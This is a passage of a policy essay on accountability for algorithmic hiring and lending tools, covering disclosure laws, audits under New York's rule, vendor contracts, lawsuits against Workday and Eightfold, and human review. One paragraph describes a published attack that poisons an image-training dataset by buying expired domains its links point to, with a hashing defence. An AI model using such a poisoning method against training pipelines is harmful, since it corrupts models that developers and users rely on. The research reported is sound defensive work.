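Ananny and Crawford conclude that accountability requires examining people, rules and software together, instead of only looking inside the model. An algorithmic system includes the people and organisations that use it, so inspecting the software reveals only part of it. Descriptions go out of date as systems change, and a company can bury the important facts under many unimportant ones. Even a complete view may not bring understanding, which often comes from trying a system out on different cases. Someone who understands the system perfectly may still have no power over those who run it.

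The point about organisations clearly holds in the hiring example. Even if the vendor published all its code, nobody would learn from it that this employer interviews only people who score 60 or more. Change over time is easier to manage, because an investigator can later match a decision to the right document if each decision record includes the version number.

The claim about understanding is right about large language models but not about short scorecards. People can also sometimes find harm by comparing outcomes across groups, without understanding how the system works. Ananny and Crawford's argument is weakest against disclosures that allow this comparison.

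Their strongest point is about power. A buyer who dislikes a product's label can choose another product, but an applicant who needs a job can't easily avoid every employer that uses a scoring tool. She also has little time to read disclosures. In 2008, when far fewer services had privacy policies, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American would need about 200 hours a year to read the policy of every website she visited. A disclosure law that relies on affected people to read and act will therefore achieve little by itself.

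### When disclosure has exposed harm

Other readers have more time and influence. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which supports AB 2013, argues that transparency can break large companies' monopoly on information about their systems. Journalists and researchers have broken that monopoly several times.

A 1975 law requires American lenders to publish data on individual mortgage applications. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup used these records to compare over two million applications and found that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances. The lenders' associations objected that the public data leave out credit scores. This was a fair criticism of the estimate, but the lenders had the scores and could have checked whether including them changed the result.

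In 2023 reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained a model that Rotterdam had used to pick welfare recipients for fraud investigations, along with its training data. By running the model on different profiles, they showed that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's risk score. In Britain, a legal charity used a freedom of information request to obtain the government's analysis of a tool that flagged benefit claims for possible fraud. The analysis, which became public in December 2024, found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

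The clearest case for open training data is LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images. Developers used it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. One version of Stable Diffusion has a fairly thorough model card, which *Learning From the Best* cites for its sections on misuse, limitations and bias. Neither the card nor a high-level summary of the kind AB 2013 requires would have revealed the images.

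In each case the investigators relied on individual records, a working model or internal test results rather than a general description. They got most of this material through older laws on public records and lending, or because a developer chose to share it. The AI Act's technical files will contain similar material, but journalists will have no right to see them.

### What disclosure costs

Companies have valid reasons to keep some of this private. A vendor that spent years finding out which test questions predict good work would lose much of its advantage if competitors could read the answer in a register. That is a good argument against publishing such details but a weak one against letting regulators inspect them, because the AI Act requires regulators to keep trade secrets confidential. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach to individual explanations in the phone contract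 case, ruling that disputed secrets should go to a regulator or court.

Disclosure can also help attackers. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for $60 they could have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, an earlier list of links. Anyone who then downloaded the images to train a model would have received whatever the new owners put there. Both this attack and the search for abusive images are possible because the lists are public. A developer that publishes its sources can reduce the risk by also publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, so that downloaders can detect any later change.

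The last drawback of disclosure is that applicants can game the score. If the vendor of the hiring tool announces that the tool deducts a point for each month out of work, applicants will describe gaps as freelance work. The woman with 58 points needs to hide only two of her ten months to reach 60. Honest applicants would then lose interviews to dishonest ones, and the score would predict less accurately.

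Secrecy gives only limited protection against this. Rejected applicants in Europe can ask for the main elements of the decision, and after a few dozen replies that mention career gaps, most recruiters and career advisers will know that gaps are penalised. A vendor is better off relying on inputs that are hard to fake. It could publish the weight of its skills test without much harm, since the easiest way to raise that score is to get better at the job.

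## How vendors' compliance tools can leave nobody answerable

Even if an employer announces that it uses a hiring tool, gives each rejected applicant a reason and posts an audit on its website, there may be nobody who has to defend a particular rejection. In that case, accountability is missing. People often use the word loosely to mean openness or good behaviour, but Bovens defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the European Union's institutions. Under his definition, an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

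The forum can be a court, a regulator, a manager or even a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can often only expose bad conduct, but a parliament may then act on the findings. If nobody could impose consequences, the actor would only be providing information. Bovens also considers transparency insufficient, because a company can publish documents that no particular forum ever examines.

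Bovens also limits accountability to past conduct. A test that a vendor runs before selling a tool can therefore supply evidence for a later dispute, but it can't replace the dispute, because the tool hasn't rejected anybody yet.

### One hiring tool and three compliance products

Suppose the employer that rejected the applicant with 58 points bought a tool that came with three extras. An explanation screen shows the main factor behind each low score. A fairness dashboard shows the impact ratio, in green if it is above 0.8. A certificate confirms that an outside firm has audited the tool.

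For this applicant, the screen displays "limited experience". Her ten-month career gap is why she didn't get an interview, but the vendor's software classifies gaps under experience, so the label isn't exactly false. The recruiter copies it into the rejection letter.

| Element of accountability | What the three products supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An actor | The names of the employer, the vendor and the auditor | A company that accepts the rejection as its own decision |
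| A forum | Readers, such as recruiters and managers | Someone whose job is to examine this rejection |
| A duty to explain and justify | The label "limited experience" | An argument that career gaps matter for this job |
| Questions | The address of the vendor's support desk | A right to an answer |
| A judgement | A green light, at a threshold the vendor picked | A finding by someone independent of both companies |
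| Consequences | None | A remedy for the applicant, or a cost to either company |

Discrimination law could fill in most of the last column if she sued. But "limited experience" sounds like an ordinary ground for rejecting someone, so she has no particular reason to sue.

### Each company points to the other

The applicant writes to ask what was wrong with her experience. The HR manager, who sees only the same label, correctly replies that the tool rated it as limited. The vendor's support desk replies, also correctly, that the tool only scores people and that the employer set the cut-off.

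The employer could check the label by entering her record again without the gap. Her score would rise from 58 to 68, and the HR manager would know what "limited experience" meant in her case. An employer that never runs this check passes on reasons it hasn't verified. The vendor chose the method that produced them, and another method might have given different reasons.

New York City's audit law puts every duty on the employer, mainly because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere. Colorado gives duties to both vendors and employers, but a company can move from one category to the other. The law firm Fisher Phillips warns that an employer that fine-tunes a model or sets its own scoring thresholds may count as a developer, with heavier documentation duties. This gives employers a reason to keep the vendor's default thresholds, whether or not they suit the job.

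Colorado's statute also doesn't address who owes the notices when a staffing agency runs the tool and the employer relies on the result. The attorney general asked for comments on this in August. An applicant in that situation may not know which company to write to.

### What the contract allows

Vendors and employers rarely publish their contracts, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from auditors. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of them providers of audits or related services under New York's law. Two interviewees said that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors kept them from getting data they needed. Another called the vendor the only adversary in the process and said they had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data.

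These are the recollections of a few people. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and the auditors who didn't take part may have had different experiences. But the interviews are consistent with an obvious weakness in the law, which places the duty on the employer even though the vendor often has the data.

Contracts can also restrict what a customer publishes. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David DeWitt published a test in which Oracle's database performed badly, and Oracle then barred customers from publishing such tests without its permission. Other software companies copied the restriction, which lawyers now call a DeWitt clause. A similar clause in a hiring tool's licence could stop an employer that finds the tool's results differ between groups from warning other employers.

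Another common term caps what the vendor has to pay if something goes wrong. Suppose an employer pays €20,000 a year for its tool, and the cap is one year's fees. If a court orders the employer to pay rejected applicants €500,000, the employer can recover at most 4% of that from the vendor. The vendor could have fixed the fault once for all its customers, but the cap gives it little financial reason to look for faults. Judges may have to decide whether Colorado's ban on shifting liability for discrimination covers such caps.

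Fisher Phillips advises employers to ask vendors in writing whether they can identify the main factors behind an individual output, and to make the contract require them to do so. A national retailer can insist on this, but a dentist hiring one receptionist will probably have to accept the standard terms.

### Who defines the test

Companies subject to a rule often help decide whom it covers. Groves and colleagues analysed the 46 comments that New York City received in the last consultation on its audit rule. Civil society groups sent 13, system developers and employment platforms sent 10, and labour unions were poorly represented. One platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the phrase "substantially assist", because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the phrase, as industry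 wanted.

Even a rule with a fixed formula leaves a lot undecided. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that New York doesn't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. Auditors can also leave out data from certain periods if they disclose the choice. One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought the guidance on selecting data was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily produce excellent results.

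Some researchers use the term "discrimination-hacking" for picking the data or model that gives the most favourable figures. As with the choice of fairness metric, nobody has to make a false statement to do this.

The dashboard in the example also resembles a real one. Gerchick and colleagues found a New York audit that relied entirely on test data and came with a traffic-light display on which every result was green. In 62% of the audits they collected, they couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for, so readers often can't tell what a good result applies to.

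### Auditors and their clients

New York requires an independent auditor, which mainly means one with no financial stake in the employer or the tool beyond the audit fee. Groves and colleagues found that people in this market do four jobs: they prepare companies for an audit, conduct it, advise on how to fix problems, or certify that someone else's audit was done properly. Some do more than one. Many had existing relationships with the companies they audited, and some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor.

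Two interviewees said that broader consulting paid better than audits, which clients buy at most once a year. An auditor who hopes to sell that consulting has a reason not to upset the client. American law bars accounting firms from selling certain other services to companies whose books they audit, but New York's audit law has no such ban. One interviewee, however, argued for working closely with clients, because helping them manage their data better had made a better audit possible.

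The market for auditors is also small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports. Almost all the tools with reports for both 2023 and 2024 had the same auditor in both years. This is hard to interpret, since a company that changed auditors might equally be looking for a more favorable opinion.

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that make a tool look respectable without seriously testing it. Some of the New York audits, such as those with randomly generated scores, fit that description. But neither Groves nor Gerchick and their colleagues measured how common the practice is, and a poor audit can also result from inexperience. The field has no accepted standard. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), practising auditors say they based their criteria for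 New York partly on the law and partly on their own experience. That is a sensible start, but it means the criteria a company has to meet depend on which auditor it hires.

Pollution control provides better evidence on the effect of who pays. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment, but it suggests that regulators can fix this kind of arrangement.

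### What is left to the applicant

If the companies and the auditor don't examine the rejection, the applicant has to. She must learn that the employer used a tool, find the audit, notice that it tested a different cut-off, and work out that "limited experience" meant her career gap. She then has to persuade someone to investigate because, according to *Null Compliance*, job seekers can't sue under New York's audit law.

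One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought a job seeker who had been harmed would face an impossible burden of proof. Another cared about candidates but didn't think an audit business could be expected to meet both their needs and its clients'. That reasonably describes a commercial service, and it is a good reason not to treat the auditor as the applicant's representative.

### How visible structures become proof

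In *Working Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016) describes a similar process in American discrimination law. Congress banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers worked that out, largely to avoid lawsuits. They created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, and other employers copied them. Judges saw these structures so often that they began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman calls this "legal endogeneity" because the companies that the law is supposed to control end up shaping what it means. Compliance is merely symbolic when the structures look right but change little.

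In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded whether the judge had shown deference, the researchers' term for treating a structure as evidence against discrimination without properly examining whether it worked.

Their starkest example is a harassment case, *Leopold v. Baccarat*. The employer's policy required a woman to report harassment first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still ruled for the employer, reasoning that "any reasonable policy will do". In another case, a power company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against employing relatives. That court checked how the company had applied the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for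 men, and ruled for the woman.

Employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred, even after the researchers accounted for the judge's politics, the type of claim and the year. The pattern was stronger among liberal judges. *When organizations rule* (2011), an earlier study of the same opinions by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, found that deference grew more common over the period.

These correlations don't prove that deference caused the wins, because a judge who has already decided for the employer has an obvious reason to mention its policies in the opinion. But *Leopold* shows that some judges do defer, and the correlations make it less likely that the case was an outlier.

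Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found the same process in privacy law through product demonstrations and interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and vendors' executives. The GDPR requires companies to assess the risks that their use of data creates for people. But one corporate lawyer told Waldman that many programmes concentrate on the company's own risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. The assessment can then become a paper trail that protects the company.

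Companies can buy much of this paperwork. ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection* notes that the privacy profession's trade association profiled 51 technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in its next report. Waldman, in *Outsourcing Privacy*, puts the number at more than 250. The vendors sell templates and partly completed assessments. As with the fairness dashboard, someone at the vendor has to decide what the law requires, and every customer that accepts the default settings adopts that interpretation, often without knowing that the law needed interpreting.

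The early stages that Edelman describes fit machine learning well. The legal terms are vague, and vendors and auditors are deciding what they mean. Visible compliance structures, such as audits, are also spreading beyond the companies that are legally required to have them. Of the first 19 New York audits that Groves and colleagues found, five came from vendors with no such duty, presumably because an audit helps to sell the tool.

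The final stage has much less evidence behind it. None of these studies shows a judge accepting a dashboard or a certificate as proof that an algorithm didn't discriminate. Legislators have come closer to doing so, with the presumptions of compliance in Colorado's repealed 2024 act and the EU's AI Act. Judges might be more suspicious of software than they were of grievance procedures, or they might be less suspicious, because an impact ratio looks more objective than a staff handbook.

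### What standard tools do well

Small employers can't build these tools themselves. A clinic that hires ten people a year has no statistician, and without a standard product it would probably do no testing. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their firm developed to automate the tests that New York City requires. They have an interest in promoting it, but they also report problems that automation didn't solve, including unreliable data and the limits of the city's metrics.

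Even a crude test can change how a company behaves. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that some clients were "frugal" with their data until the first results pointed to a problem, and then provided full access. Another said that audits left companies with a single document describing their system. Staff who had never thought about the tool could then see that they were entitled to an opinion on it. These records can also become evidence in a lawsuit, a risk that companies avoid if they keep no records.

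Symbolic structures can still be useful. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a response to Edelman, argues that the managerial approach to compliance doesn't always harm equality. Waldman accepts that many companies take their privacy offices seriously, and that talk of corporate risk gets executives' attention, since a GDPR fine can reach 4% of global revenue.

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Research that Krieger and colleagues cite suggests part of an answer. Diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, but agreements between federal contractors and the government increased the number of female and minority managers. Those agreements set goals and timetables that the government could enforce.

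### When the same tool makes someone answerable

The hiring tool's three extras could support a similar arrangement with fairly modest changes. Suppose the contract requires the vendor to record each score and the model version that produced it, and lets the employer rerun any case. The employer names a manager who must answer complaints within 30 days and can reverse a rejection. When the applicant writes, the manager reruns her case without the career gap and gets a score of 68. The manager can no longer just cite "limited experience" and must either show that career gaps matter for this job or give her the interview. If the applicant disputes the answer, a regulator or court can obtain the record.

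The dashboard would use the employer's real applicants and cut-off of 60, so it would display 0.68 instead of a green light. The employer would have to investigate that number and write down what it found. The vendor would pay a share of any damages in proportion to its fault.

Outside bodies would have to require stricter audits, because few companies will volunteer to pay for them. Groves and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors, creating an oversight board like the one for American accounting firms, and placing audit duties on vendors as well as employers. One of their interviewees would require vendors to publish the audits of every employer that uses their tool. An employer with an unusually low ratio would then stand out from others using the same software and find it harder to blame the vendor.

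## Lawsuits, regulators' access and human review as routes to accountability

A company is accountable for a rejection when someone can make it pay damages, open its files or reverse its decision. Notices, audits and explanations can supply the evidence needed to do so, but they have supplied almost none so far in the largest American lawsuit over hiring software.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

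Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large American vendor, and got none of them. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. The federal anti-discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. But she let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the statutes define "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Other courts had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional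 function like hiring to it. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers let its software reject applicants, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a human contractor. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC had supported vendor liability in a brief.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor sells employers a tool that it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employers don't know this. The employers lack intent, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

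The theory has a limit, because Lin distinguished Workday's alleged role from that of software that applies an employer's own criteria "in a rote way". A vendor that only sorts applicants by a cut-off the employer picked might therefore have a defence. The vendor of the hypothetical hiring tool would struggle to use that defence because it chose the penalty for career gaps itself.

At this stage Mobley only had to show that his claim was plausible. His evidence of automation included a rejection that arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. and a boast on Workday's website about "automatically dispositioning" candidates. Neither piece of evidence came from a legally required disclosure.

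### Fifteen thousand applicants and no ages

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over forty join the age claim. Workday had objected that its system can't reject anyone without the employer's participation and that employers choose whether to use its AI features (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Lin held that the central issue, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, was "susceptible to common proof" (quoted in MLex, *Workday AI discrimination claims win preliminary collective status*, 2025). Workday had said that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) concluded that the group could include hundreds of millions of people.

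In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software uses employment gaps as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The applicant with 58 points could make a similar argument if illness had caused her ten-month gap. Workday denies the claims and says its tools assess only qualifications.

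On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

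These problems are serious for the plaintiffs, but most of them come from missing records. A notice like the one Colorado will require from January would have told each applicant whether a tool influenced the decision. An audit like New York's would have been less useful because it doesn't cover age.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, presenting the plaintiffs' declarations as a sign that the disputed features made no difference. In those declarations, the plaintiffs report rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a lawsuit about rejections because employers rejected them, so the plaintiffs would report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features lowered their chances considerably.

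The hearing on 9 March 2027, four years after the case began, will decide only whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that the age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate impact claim, so a higher court could end this part of the case on legal grounds alone.

### Suing for the file

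In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued another hiring vendor, Eightfold AI, on a theory that doesn't require them to prove discrimination. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants from outside sources, such as social media, and rates each person's fit for a job from 0 to 5. They argue that this rating is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If so, applicants have a right to know about the report, to see it before an employer rejects them because of it, and to dispute errors.

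The Act covers companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or that its customers provide. If that is right, it can argue that its software only helps employers read their own files. In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance close to the plaintiffs' position, but it withdrew the guidance the following year.

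If the plaintiffs won, vendors would have to pay damages for ignoring applicants' right to see information. The Act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of loss, so a million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. But the right to dispute errors would not help an applicant whose file correctly records a career gap.

### What an attorney general found at a student lender

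In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by Andrea Campbell, the attorney general of Massachusetts. Campbell alleged several faults in how Earnest decided on loans:

- Its model counted the average default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage.
- A separate rule automatically refused applicants who were not citizens and had no green card.
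- Earnest had trained models on its staff's earlier discretionary decisions and had not tested its models for disparate impact.
- Its notices gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons.

The last allegation is the easiest to prove. An investigator can check the notice against the lender's record of the decision, without comparing groups or assessing a business justification. The duty to give reasons helped even though the notices were wrong, because a false notice is itself a violation. But discovering that a notice was false required access to the lender's records, which the borrowers did not have.

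The settlement also requires Earnest to test its models, keep written policies on their use and report to the attorney general. These terms affect future applicants, which a payment alone might not. No judge examined the allegations, so the case doesn't establish that a college's default rate is an unlawful input. Massachusetts has its own discrimination law, so a similar case there would not depend on the CFPB's reading of the federal credit statute.

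### European liability law mostly leaves out discrimination

European law can make a company disprove discrimination. A 1989 Court of Justice case concerned Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer that paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility. Employees couldn't tell what had raised or lowered their pay, and women earned almost 7% less than men on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

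A rejected applicant could argue that a secret scoring model deserves the same treatment, but she would still need the averages. A trade union brought the *Danfoss* case and had figures for employees, whereas rejected applicants rarely know each other or have anyone to collect their results.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have addressed part of this difficulty. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it expected no agreement.

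The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. A claimant who presents a plausible case can get a court order requiring the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the judge presumes that the product was defective. The judge can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

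The directive's rules on evidence would suit a case about a hiring model well, but it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional use. Its recitals state that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. A person injured by a robot lawnmower will therefore get more help with evidence than an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool. The applicant can still sue under equality law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if a company unlawfully withheld an explanation, but for the GDPR claim she has to prove that the lack of an explanation harmed her.

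### What an investigator can learn at each level of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that investigators need more than the ability to try inputs and watch the outputs. For the invented hiring tool, the levels of access would reveal different facts:

| Access | What an investigator could establish | What would remain unknown |
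|---|---|---|
| Outputs for test CVs | Removing a ten-month gap adds 10 points | How many real applicants this affects |
| Records of real applicants | At the cut-off of 60, the women's impact ratio is 0.68 | The rule that produces the scores |
| The model itself | It subtracts 1 point for each month out of work | Why the vendor chose that penalty |
| Design files, settings and emails | The vendor copied managers' past choices, and the employer chose 60 | Whatever nobody wrote down |

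Testing a model's outputs finds only the problems someone thinks to test for. If a model uses 30 yes-or-no inputs, an investigator can test each one separately in 31 runs, but testing every combination would take over a billion. An investigator who can examine the model itself can look for the combinations that matter. Casper and colleagues point out that a company can allow this through a secure connection without handing over a copy, which addresses much of the concern about trade secrets.

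Later research strengthens the case against relying on outputs. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that changes its model after an audit but keeps the answers it gave the auditor. If the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing test cases estimates the gap between groups better than random sampling. Records have weaknesses too. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated audits in *Access Denied* (2025) and found that removing details from records to protect privacy could make estimates of the gap between groups unreliable.

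In discrimination cases, I would prioritize records of real decisions over the model's internal numbers, because judges ask how a practice affected actual applicants. In Mobley's case, the lack of data on applicants' ages is a bigger obstacle than any missing weights. The AI Act sets similar priorities. Once its high-risk duties apply, regulators can demand documentation and training data, but can obtain source code only if it is necessary and other tests have proved insufficient.

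Regulators' access to data can also clear a company. After complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator examined the lending data and found no unlawful discrimination. For each complaint, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income or missed payments.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines that investigation and 14 other American enforcement actions to identify what investigators need that researchers don't supply. At least six of the 15 had ended in settlements by May 2025. The list isn't exhaustive, because American agencies and courts keep separate and often incomplete records.

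Investigators need better ways to search for less discriminatory models, and they lack ways to trace bias from one score into another. Tenants in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent, a screening company, relied on credit scores that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that it ignored the part of the rent guaranteed by housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change its screening. There is no standard method for calculating how much of the harm in such a case comes from the credit score and how much from the tool that uses it.

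Most fairness research assumes complete data, but investigators may have only code fragments and old logs, and may face a company that wants them to fail. Chien and colleagues call for methods of reconstructing earlier versions of a model from such material, and for better ways to handle cases where people's group membership is unknown. For example, Allstate, an insurer that settled a race discrimination case in 2007, could not notify the people who might have had a claim because it kept no record of its customers' race.

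The mortgage records that lenders must publish have also helped plaintiffs in court. Applicants who sued Navy Federal Credit Union in 2023 cited research based on those records, which gave them evidence of racial disparities before a court had ordered any disclosure.

### What makes a human review meaningful

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to have a human intervene in certain fully automated decisions, but doesn't define what the reviewer must do. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities add that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person provides.

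The Colorado Department of Law's August draft was much more specific. It proposed that, where feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Managers could not steer or punish the reviewer, and the reviewer could not use an automated decision tool for help. The company would have to answer within 45 days, give reasons tied to the affected person's evidence, and record what the reviewer looked at.

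The statute requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, the company would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable, given its size, the cost and the harm to the person. If the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need such as housing, the draft would presume that review was reasonable. Ogletree, an employers' law firm, thinks this presumption could cover dismissals.

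Crenshaw objected to the October revision, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with power to override the decision. That reading seems too narrow, because the August draft cites the statute as also requiring the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, and somebody has to define what counts as such evidence.

One example in the draft shows how little a review could involve. When a shop's tool refuses a customer a credit card, the reviewer may stop after confirming that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If the employer reviewed the 58-point rejection this way, it would confirm that the tool had correctly subtracted ten points. The draft expects a fuller review if the applicant says the tool used the wrong factors, but she can say so only if she knows that it counted her career gap. A vague explanation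 therefore weakens the review too. In the comment on Contestability, Thornhill asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker considered. Thornhill also asks for the employer's reasons for acting on a score, in addition to the factors behind the score.

### Whether reviewers correct the tool

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, a human in the process can make a faulty tool seem acceptable and take the blame for its mistakes. Before using a tool, an agency would have to show evidence that its form of oversight works, under Green's proposal.

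Practice in Poland supports his concern. From 2014, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without a biased recommendation, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair, and their own biases also affected the results.

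Explanations don't reliably help people judge a system's recommendations. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

More encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that once displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Unlike most participants in experiments, the staff had other information about each family and were used to making these decisions.

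Overriding a tool doesn't always improve the decision. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that had introduced a job test. Managers who more often overruled the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. A rule that counts overrides as proof of meaningful review would reward some bad decisions. Colorado's August draft came close to such a rule for full reversals.

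Most of this research concerns staff who see a recommendation while making a routine decision. A reviewer who receives a complaint has an advantage over them, because the applicant can point to a specific mistake and send evidence. That makes review on request more promising than routine oversight, provided people request it.

### How few people ask, and what it would cost if more did

People seldom use their right to have a say in automated decisions. In a 2019 EU survey, about four in ten people had heard of this right, and fewer than one in ten had used it. There are better figures from American health insurance on what happens when people challenge a decision, although people as well as software make these decisions. In 2023, private Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients appealed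 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

Successful appeals therefore changed about 10% of all refusals. Patients who did not appeal may have had weaker cases, so fewer than four-fifths of them might have won. But an insurer that loses most appeals can still save money if nearly nine in ten patients never appeal. A regulator could counter this by checking a random sample of uncontested decisions.

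Lawsuits depend on a similarly small number of people. Experts cited in Claims Journal think there have been few cases over hiring tools because many applicants don't know that employers use them and because suing over new technology is complicated. In Colorado, according to the National Law Review, affected people can't sue under the new act, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it.

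Companies worry that many people will request human review. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and each review takes 45 minutes. Reviews would take 150 hours a year if 2% of those applicants asked for one, and 3,750 hours, the work of about two full-time employees, if half did. Crenshaw fairly criticizes Colorado for publishing no quantitative estimate of such costs, although the test of commercial reasonableness should spare companies the most expensive reviews.

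Liability could also drive useful tools off the market, and employers might then go back to human recruiters who also discriminate and leave fewer records. This objection is weaker against claims like Mobley's, because a company with a good justification can defend its tool under disparate impact law. It is stronger against the Eightfold suit, because under the Fair Credit Reporting Act a vendor could owe enormous damages for failing to send the right documents even if its model were accurate and fair.
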